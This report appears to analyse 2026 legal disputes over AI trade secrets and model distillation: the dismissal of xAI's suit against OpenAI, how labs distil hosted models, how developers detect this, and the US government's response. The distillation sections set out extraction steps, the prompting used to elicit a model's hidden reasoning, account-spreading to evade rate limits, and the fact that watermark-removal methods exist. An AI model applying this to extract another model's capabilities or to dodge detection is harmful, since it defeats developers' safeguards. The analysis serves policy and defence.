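OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they make liability plausible. When an innocent explanation fits the facts equally well, the plaintiff must add something that tends to rule it out, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026).

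Lin considered each departure separately in a tentative ruling, *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

| Former xAI employee | What xAI alleged | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Copied source code during recruitment and revealed secrets in an interview presentation | Any sign that OpenAI encouraged the copying or knew the presentation contained secrets; he never worked there |
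| Jimmy Fraiture | Copied source code and a video of Musk the day after accepting OpenAI's offer | Any sign that he used them at OpenAI |
| A finance executive | Reacted with hostility when xAI asked him to certify that he had kept its information confidential | Any sign that he used secrets at OpenAI |
| Two other employees | Shared information with an unnamed third party | Any sign that it was a trade secret, or that they shared it for OpenAI's benefit |
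| Another employee | Tried to reach xAI's information | Success |
| Two more employees | Left for OpenAI | Any specific act |

### Why eight departures were not enough

Lin dismissed the suit on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI might have good claims against a couple of former employees who had joined OpenAI, but the suit was against OpenAI.

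Eight people leaving at around the same time shows that a rival was recruiting hard, but the rival could have wanted only their skills and not their files. xAI's best evidence of misconduct by OpenAI was a set of messages between Li and an OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The recruiter sent Li a link to a cloud storage site and, four hours after Li downloaded the source code, sent him the message "nw!". xAI read this as "no way!", an excited reaction to getting the code, while OpenAI said it meant "no worries". According to Belanger, Lin found that even xAI's reading did not show that anyone at OpenAI had requested or opened the files.

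Fraiture's case was harder for OpenAI because he did go to work there. He said he had deleted the files before he started. xAI had no evidence that he used them afterwards, so it wanted the court to infer use from the copying and his similar job at OpenAI. Lin wrote in her tentative ruling that this would expose a company to liability whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from their previous employer, which she called "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

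xAI had also brought a claim under California's unfair-competition law. In the same tentative ruling Lin rejected it because California's own trade-secret statute replaces other civil claims based on the same misappropriation. An owner therefore cannot avoid the requirements of trade-secret law by calling the conduct unfair.

xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, saying that the company should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

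### Li's interview presentation

xAI's amended complaint concentrated on one event. While OpenAI was recruiting Li, he allegedly gave its engineers a presentation that revealed how xAI had refined Grok 4 after the initial training. These methods would be algorithmic secrets of the most valuable kind, and Li could have explained them without handing over a single file.

xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential" to show that OpenAI knew it was hearing secrets. This argument worked only if Li had shown the slide or read it aloud. OpenAI's engineers also had to take the word to refer to xAI's information, when it could have referred to Li's promise to keep his recruitment private. Finally, they had to realise that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. Mondaq notes that each of these steps had an innocent explanation that xAI had not ruled out.

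Lin also ruled that even if Li revealed secrets in the presentation, OpenAI did not acquire them just by hearing it, because she read "acquisition" as requiring active conduct. She held that OpenAI had not induced the disclosure by asking Li about his past projects and working out where he would fit. Employers do this routinely, and Lin warned that ruling otherwise could make them liable whenever they asked about a candidate's past work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the case without leave to amend because she considered another attempt futile.

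A company that passively receives a rival's trade secrets can still be liable if it uses them. If OpenAI had trained a model with Li's methods after xAI complained, it could have been liable, because by then it would have had reason to know where the methods came from. But xAI had no facts suggesting that OpenAI had done so. The law firm Beck Reed Riden notes that the court never addressed how xAI could prove such use.

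xAI gave notice of appeal on 13 July. Hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to Blumberg, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. It argued that xAI had sued to discourage employees from joining a rival, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) reports. To win, OpenAI had to show both that the claim had no real basis and that xAI had acted in bad faith. The court refused on 30 September. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports that the judge found xAI's allegations inadequate but not "objectively specious". A rich developer can therefore bring a weak case against a competitor without necessarily paying for the defence, which may be enough to make some engineers think twice about moving.

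### What a successful owner can get

An injunction is usually the most urgent remedy, because a court can issue one before the secret spreads. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an injunction may not forbid a departing employee from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. It also may not conflict with state laws that protect the right to work in one's profession. The order against Li came close to these limits, because it barred him from working on generative AI at any competitor. It was easier to justify because it was temporary and would end once the files were gone.

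The Li order also provided for forensic inspection, which is often how an owner learns what an employee took. An owner that wins can recover its losses plus any of the defendant's profits not already counted in those losses. A court can instead award a reasonable royalty, and for wilful and malicious misappropriation it can add up to twice the damages. Such awards take years to win and may not survive an appeal. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies and ordered a new trial, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The trial court had wrongly told the jury that the defendant, XP Power, had to prove that others could have discovered the claimed secrets lawfully.

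In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order federal officers to seize property without warning the defendant. The owner must show, among other things, that the defendant would evade an ordinary order and would destroy, move or hide the material if warned. The court keeps what the officers take and holds a hearing within seven days. A seizure could work well against an engineer who has a model's weights on a drive at home, but it is nearly useless once he has sent copies to servers abroad.

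Any of these remedies requires the owner to explain its secrets to a court, and potentially to the rival it is suing. Courts let the parties file documents under seal and limit the most sensitive material to outside lawyers and approved experts. Federal law also bars a judge from disclosing a claimed trade secret before the owner can explain, under seal, why it should stay confidential. These precautions protect source code better than training methods, because an expert can leave code on a locked computer but will remember a good idea and may later advise another AI company.

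### Stronger complaints against hiring companies

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's second defeat, and its complaint alleges the kind of facts that xAI lacked. Mondaq describes the main allegations. Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer, allegedly kept an Apple laptop and used a login bug to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, allegedly asked candidates about unreleased products by their internal codenames and told them to bring real parts and prototypes to interviews. Apple also says that Tan and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document on security checks for departing staff, and that OpenAI had a supplier use Apple's secret metal-finishing technique.

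If Apple proves these claims, it will have shown acquisition, inducement, knowledge and use. OpenAI replied that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". OpenAI can also cite a case that Apple won in 2020, in which a California court held that an employee may use his own knowledge to benefit a new employer.

Apple's secrets concern devices, where a battery or a metal finish can be physical evidence. xAI's case is closer to a dispute between two companies that label data for AI developers. In April 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against a company that had interviewed and then hired its rival's employee. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports that the order bars the defendants from using, disclosing or destroying information allegedly obtained in the process. Courts in California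 will therefore sometimes restrain a hiring company, but neither of these suits tests how an owner would prove that a rival used a secret training method.

### Employee mobility and what it costs developers

California voids almost all agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Since January 2024, employees have been able to sue over such agreements, even if they signed them in another state. California courts also reject the theory of inevitable disclosure, which many other states accept. Under that theory, a trade-secret owner can act against a former employee whose new job is so similar that he is bound to use what he knows. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that a California appeals court refused to adopt the theory in 2002 because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete.

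Lin's rulings follow from that policy. If a similar job and a suspicious departure were enough to sue the new employer, companies would avoid hiring from competitors, and engineers would in practice lose the freedom to change jobs that California law gives them. xAI has benefited from this freedom too, since Musk launched it in 2023 with researchers who had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

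A developer can lose a valuable method and have no remedy against the company that gained it. The owner needs evidence that the rival induced the disclosure or used the secret, and the rival holds most of that evidence. Lin refused to pause the case, so xAI had to find the facts without a court's power to compel answers. Suing the employee first can help, since the owner can question him under oath and examine his devices. But Li never worked at OpenAI, so he may not know what its engineers did with his presentation.

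Lin was probably right to dismiss the suit. xAI offered almost no facts about OpenAI's own conduct, and a rule loose enough to save its complaint would have covered much ordinary hiring. Her reading of "acquisition" is more debatable. It allows a company to listen to a detailed account of a competitor's methods without liability, as long as it did not ask for the secrets and does not use them. The condition against use offers limited protection because use is so hard to detect. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit can decide whether listening can count as acquisition when the listener has good reason to suspect a breach of confidence.

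Developers are in a much better position when an employee takes files than when he leaves with only what he remembers. xAI quickly got an order that covered Li's devices and led to him losing the job at OpenAI, without showing that OpenAI had done anything wrong. But a forensic examiner could not have deleted what Li remembered, so a Californian developer has to protect that kind of knowledge by limiting how many people learn it and giving them reasons to stay, such as shares that vest over several years.

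## Enforcing terms of use against distillation

A competitor needs accounts to distil a rival's model by training on its answers, and anyone who opens an account must accept the developer's terms of use. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited using its services "to train competing AI models" without its approval, and Google's terms for software developers forbade building "models that compete with the Services". Anthropic also refuses to sell access in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese laboratory breaks its rules by opening an account.

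In early 2026 all three companies reported that Chinese competitors had broken these terms. The companies have mostly responded by closing accounts and changing their models, because they have no easy legal way to punish a foreign laboratory.

### How a competitor distils a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers. Customers send it prompts, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of prompts automatically. A competitor can turn the answers into a better model in four steps:

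1. It chooses a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and writes prompts that exercise it.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model (the "teacher") and saves the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains its own model (the "student") to give the remaining answers to the same prompts.

The last step usually means adjusting the student's weights to minimise

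L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where N is the number of examples, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to that answer. L is large when the student would rarely have written what the teacher wrote, and it falls as the student learns to imitate. The calculation uses nothing from the teacher except its text.

A few thousand good answers can be enough for useful distillation. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

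A competitor can also ask the teacher model to grade the student model's attempts, then reward the student for high grades. The teacher's most valuable output is its reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that these steps can contain information that the final answer omits, so OpenAI tries to hide them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic found that operators linked to Alibaba had added the same instruction to every request, which made Anthropic's model, Claude, write out its reasoning before answering.

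IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* cautions that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned and do not always improve it. Outsiders also find it hard to measure how much a student gained. A developer that sued for damages would therefore struggle to say how much the copying had cost it.

### 16 million exchanges from 24,000 accounts

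On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. An exchange is one prompt and its answer. The three laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which gives an average of

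16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted. If they ran for 60 days, the average account sent about 11 prompts a day, which a programmer could easily send in a morning. A limit low enough to stop that account would also stop many honest customers. It would not stop the campaign, because the laboratory could spread the same work over more accounts. With a cap of 500 exchanges per account, the laboratory would need 32,000 accounts instead of 24,000. Resellers supply accounts in bulk. Anthropic found one proxy service, a business that resells access to models, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those that Anthropic banned.

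The campaigns also varied widely around the average. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers, and the figures it published for three of them can be compared. The Alibaba figures come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and the others from Infobae. Zhipu is known outside China as Z.AI.

| Developer | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
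|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Moonshot | about 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

A daily limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts and perhaps Zhipu's, but it could not have caught Moonshot's. Anthropic said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and shown those customers Claude's replies. Those prompts came from people with real problems, so they would also have looked more natural than prompts written for training.

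Being exposed in February does not seem to have deterred Moonshot. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to it between May and July, almost seven times the earlier count. Some of that increase may reflect better detection.

### Finding a campaign and naming the culprit

Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Prompts can also reveal a campaign. In Anthropic's example, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is harmless on its own, but much more suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Semafor reports that OpenAI watches for users who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. A business testing a chatbot might do any of these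 for an innocent reason, so no single sign is strong evidence of distillation.

Anthropic then has to link the accounts to a company. It compared network addresses, technical infrastructure and metadata (the information that accompanies each request). In some cases other companies confirmed what it saw. It says that metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

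This is good evidence if Anthropic has described it correctly. The exact totals are less certain because proxy services mix a laboratory's requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic had to separate them. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in naming each laboratory but gave no error rate.

A developer can look for more evidence once the suspected student is on the market. One method is to compare the two models' outputs and check whether they are more alike than those of unrelated models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tried this on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the models that their test flagged did derive from the suspected source, and the test found 80% to 90% of all those that did. The test would probably do worse at detecting distillation, because the derived models in the study had started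 from another model's weights, whereas a distilled student starts from its own and should carry a fainter trace. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

Watermarks are another way to detect distillation. The teacher slightly favours certain words according to a secret pattern, and a student trained on enough of its text picks up the same habit. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan et al., 2025) reports two methods that completely removed the inherited pattern. One rewrote the training text, and the other cancelled the pattern while the student was generating its answers, without losing what it had learned. A negative test therefore does not show that a model wasn't distilled from the teacher. A positive test is stronger evidence, but the student may have learned from teacher outputs that other people had posted online.

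Outsiders can confirm much less about distillation than the developer can. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Military Times, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained models on the outputs of American models. One army intelligence unit described having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then training a Chinese model on the summaries. Reuters could establish this because the researchers had published what they did, which commercial laboratories rarely do. When American officials claimed in July that Moonshot had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model, the company denied it, and *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim. Outsiders can compare models and check release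 dates, but only the developer, its cloud partners and the proxy services have the account records, which a court could order them to produce.

### Four legal grounds

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had judged the conduct a breach of their terms. A developer would not have to prove that anything was secret. The professional network LinkedIn won a breach-of-contract claim in 2022 against hiQ, an American company that had copied LinkedIn users' profiles and directed contractors to use fake accounts.

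If a proxy service opened the accounts, a Chinese laboratory can argue, as hiQ could not, that it never agreed to the terms. The developer would then have to show that the service was acting for the laboratory, or that the laboratory had induced the service to break its contract. Anthropic says it traced accounts to DeepSeek's own researchers, which would help it answer this defence. A contract claim over copied text can also conflict with copyright law. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that copies and sells public web data, partly because X was trying to control copying that federal copyright law left unrestricted.

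The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can enforce it, and a computer's owner can sue under it after losing at least $5,000 in a year, for instance by investigating the intrusion. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a policeman did not break it when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though he did so for a forbidden purpose. A customer who uses a genuine account to train a forbidden model seems to be in a similar position. The law is more likely to cover a laboratory that has been refused service and returns under false names. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that this law may fit the conduct more directly than trade-secret law does.

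Trade-secret law is hard to apply to distillation because the developer sells its outputs to the public. IAPS argues that the capabilities extracted through millions of answers might together count as a trade secret, but it calls this a novel interpretation. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives the idea some support. In that case, a federal appeals court held that using a robot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website might be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A claim over hidden reasoning would be stronger than one over ordinary answers, because the developer never offers the reasoning for sale and takes measures to conceal it. A competitor's use of false identities would help to show improper means.

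Copyright is the weakest legal basis for a claim, because a model's answer often has no human author. OpenAI and Anthropic also give their customers whatever rights they hold in the outputs, so they have little copyright left to enforce.

### Who could sue, and where

Anthropic or OpenAI could sue a Chinese laboratory in a California court and ask for damages and an order to stop. If the laboratory ignored the case, the court could rule against it by default, but the developer would still need assets to seize or a Chinese court willing to enforce the judgment. Criminal charges would also be hard to enforce while the defendants stay in China. Alibaba would be the easiest of the accused companies to reach, because its shares trade in New York and it does business around the world. A developer could also sue a proxy service in the country where the service operates. Shutting the service down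 would cut off several laboratories at once, unless it reopened under another name.

Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that developers had only suspended accounts, and this has mostly remained true. In its February post, Anthropic listed better detection, stricter identity checks, sharing information with other companies and changes to its models, but did not announce a lawsuit. After that post, Just Security said that companies that had extracted model capabilities faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences.

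Developers have good reasons not to sue over distillation. A developer that sued would have to explain how it detects distillation, and the defendant would learn how to avoid detection next time. The defendant could also demand to know where the developer got its own training data.

### Isn't distillation what everyone does?

Distillation is an ordinary technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image model into smaller versions for others to use. OpenAI sells distillation as a service. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, therefore distinguishes authorised distillation from the adversarial kind. The American companies object to others distilling their models without permission.

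AI developers that prohibit distillation may sometimes train on competitors' outputs without permission themselves. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) mentions speculation that some laboratories train commercial models on reasoning taken from direct competitors. China's government says that American companies engage in similar practices. If that is true, a rule that punished only Chinese companies would be hard to defend as a rule about theft.

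Critics also point out that American developers trained their models on other people's writing without permission. Just Security reports that Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's disclosure by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Just Security replies that authors can sue American developers in American courts, while the developers have no comparable way to reach a laboratory in China. It also distinguishes copying from the web from the deliberate use of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The first point is right, but the second is less convincing. The judge in the authors' case ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not that it could build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic's legal trouble came from how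 it obtained the books, and the best argument against MiniMax and Moonshot is also about how they obtained the answers.

The charge of hypocrisy therefore weakens the claim that learning from someone else's output is wrong in itself, but it does much less to excuse false identities. In 2025, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended that Congress make it a crime to break a company's ban on distillation in its terms of use. A law aimed at the fraud would be safer, because the proposed law would let a private company decide, by editing its terms, what its customers could go to prison for.

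### Llama and other open-weight licences

A developer that releases its weights for download gives up most of the tools described above. It has no accounts to close or traffic to monitor, so it depends on a licence. Under the best-known example, Meta's licence for its Llama models, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission from Meta. Others may use the model commercially if they credit Llama and follow a policy that forbids, among other things, military uses.

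Meta has relaxed its rule on distillation. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' outputs to improve a competing language model. Licences since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, allow this if the new model's name begins with "Llama".

Some breaches are easy to see. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose name, on a literal reading of the licence, should have begun with "Llama". Others come to light when researchers publish their methods or when someone compares two sets of weights. If the accused company has also released its model, anyone can make that comparison, and copied weights are much easier to recognise than copied answers. The provenance test by Nikolić and colleagues was designed for this situation and needs only the model's outputs. Outsiders cannot run such a test on a private copy inside a company or a military network.

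Enforcing terms of use is harder than detecting violations. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and against its policy. It could declare the licence terminated, but it had few other ways to act because the weights were already public and could not be recalled.

When a user breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence, the developer can often sue for copyright infringement, because the user has lost permission to copy the code. Meta may not be able to do this, because copyright probably does not protect model weights. It would then have only a contract claim against those who accepted its licence. Such a licence works best on large Western companies, whose lawyers read it before anyone downloads the model.

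### Did safeguards slow Z.AI?

Technical safeguards may already have done more than the threat of a lawsuit. In November 2026 Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the company had planned to release the model that month, and one of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame.

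That claim comes from one anonymous source, and the word "partly" allows for other causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built its previous release, and an increase that large can easily delay a project. New American limits on renting computing power abroad are a less likely cause of the missed date, because they took effect only on 19 November. The same source expected them to cause further delay.

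A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to distil the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but switched to the older Opus 4.6 when Fable's defences proved too hard to break. Both companies apparently looked for an easier target. One developer's safeguards can therefore protect its own model while sending distillers to a competitor, so safeguards will slow distillers for long only if most leading developers adopt them.

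OpenAI has published results from a test in which automated attackers tried to recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. This is a large improvement, although OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models. Even 0.2% could matter to someone who tries often enough. At that rate, 16 million attempts would yield 32,000 pieces of hidden reasoning, three times the number of examples in the Shanghai experiment, though so many attempts would be much easier to detect.

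Hiding the reasoning does not protect the answers, which customers must be able to read. Researchers are working on ways to make a model's output less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* proposes one such defence, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the reasoning that a model shows. If a developer takes these defences too far, its paying customers get worse answers too.

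The safeguards probably delay Chinese developers' next releases somewhat. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the safeguards mainly affect post-training, the stage at which a developer refines a model's skills between major releases. He expected limits on computing power to have a major effect on pretraining, the much larger job of building a new flagship model. A developer needs the government to restrict a competitor's access to chips, though it can make its own models' answers harder to collect without that help.

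## Washington's response to distillation by Chinese developers

By early December 2026, American officials had publicly accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but had apparently not penalised any of them for it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. A month later Reuters asked the Commerce Department for comment, and the department pointed to earlier official statements, including a July threat of sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. One of the six developers, Zhipu (also called Z.AI), was already on the Entity List, but the government had added it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military.

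In 2026, officials issued a memo, a diplomatic cable, a public threat and a technical advisory, and a House committee approved a bill. These steps stopped short of punishment, and hardly any of them required anyone outside the government to do anything.

### A bill, a memo and a cable

On 15 April, Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's page on the bill (2026). The bill appears to have gone no further by December. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reported that Congress might attach it to the year's defence authorisation bill.

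The bill as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must also bypass the owner's access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials could infer the attacker's purpose from the volume and timing of the queries or from coordinated accounts, much the same evidence that Anthropic uses. Under this definition, officials would not have to argue over whether distillation is trade-secret theft. But because breaking such terms is enough, a developer could widen the reach of American sanctions by rewriting its customer contract.

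Most of the bill's duties fall on government departments. The State Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out such attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts for them, and would publish a list of the attackers. The Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days and set up a confidential channel through which developers could voluntarily share information. In the same period, the committee that runs the Entity List would have to vote on adding offenders. Read literally, the bill as introduced requires this vote only for entities that officials identify after finishing the first assessment, so the companies accused in 2026 might escape it unless officials caught them again. The President could also choose to freeze an offender's American assets.

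The bill would work slowly even if Congress passed it promptly. If the President signed it on 31 December 2026, the first assessment would be due on 29 June 2027 and the committee's vote by 29 July, more than a year after Moonshot released the model that provoked the loudest accusations. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $35 million up to 2031, including the cost of five extra employees, and expected the new penalties to affect "very few additional people and entities".

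The day after the committee's vote, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum called NSTM-4 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He promised that the administration would tell American developers what it knew about the attackers, help developers coordinate with one another, work with them on best practices, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The memo places no duty on developers and does not commit the government to adopting any measures against the foreign actors.

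Help with coordination may be the most useful of these promises. A distiller that one company bans can move to another, and the companies could catch it sooner if they exchanged details of suspicious accounts. Just Security reports that the companies share little because they are unsure what they may exchange under antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing cybersecurity information. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, has asked both agencies for similar guidance on distillation, which would cost the government almost nothing to issue.

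On 24 April the State Department reportedly sent a cable telling American diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* quotes the instruction to raise "concerns over adversaries' extraction and distillation of U.S. A.I. models". The department also sent Beijing a formal message. The cable bound only the diplomats, but Washington would need the help of the governments they spoke to in order to shut down proxy services outside China.

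### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. American technology shares fell. Within a week Kratsios accused the company of having "developed a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, as Lawfare, a national-security publication, reported. He said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had misused Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

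Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then made the administration's most explicit threat. In a post on X quoted by The Straits Times, he said both sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when covert distillation by Chinese firms amounted to theft of intellectual property. He did not say at what point distillation becomes theft. He also set no deadline in the words reporters quoted, and made no demand that Moonshot could meet. Moonshot therefore had no new legal duty and little idea how to avoid sanctions.

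Kratsios praised "legitimate AI distillation", which produces smaller and more efficient models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* concluded that the administration was treating small-scale or authorised distillation as normal and industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft. This distinction allows the administration to threaten Moonshot while still supporting open-weight models, which many American businesses use.

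The public evidence against Moonshot was thin in July. The company told Chinese media that K3 had improved because of changes to its architecture, according to VOA. Outside researchers doubted the accusation. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether the makers of recent Chinese models had distilled OpenAI's systems. That same week, British and American government testers found that K3's cyber skills were significantly below those of other frontier models, which suggests that any copying of Fable was incomplete.

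Officials may find it easier to build a case about chips than about distillation. Rules on chip exports already exist, and a shipment of chips leaves invoices and serial numbers, while a distilled skill leaves far less evidence in the finished model. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips. An official told Schwartz that discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were only preliminary.

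### Six companies named in September

The government gave much more detail on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that distillation campaigns were "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies also alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including the latest version of Fable, to train K3 and an earlier model.

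The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which had alarmed investors because it suggested that a company could build a leading model very cheaply. They said the figure left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about Beijing's role. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies described the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is not an accusation that the government ordered them.

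The advisory is voluntary. In its announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA only advised network defenders to use the guidance and adopt the listed defences. One recommendation was that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that honest customers could be wrongly suspected and unknowingly receive worse answers. A developer that tried this would risk complaints from its own customers, and having followed a voluntary advisory would probably be a poor defence.

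The advisory may matter more for future sanctions than for developers' defences. Three agencies have now publicly identified specific companies, models and dates. Adding those companies to the Entity List requires such findings, and until September most of the public ones came from the developers, who have a commercial interest in the outcome.

### Three ways to penalise a foreign developer

The executive branch does not have to wait for H.R. 8283, because it already has three main tools.

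| Tool | What officials need | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that the developer acts against US security or foreign-policy interests | Suppliers need a licence to send it controlled American items, and officials normally refuse |
| Emergency-powers sanctions | A national emergency declared by the President, and conduct that the sanctions order covers | Anything from a ban on particular services to a freeze on all its American property and dealings |
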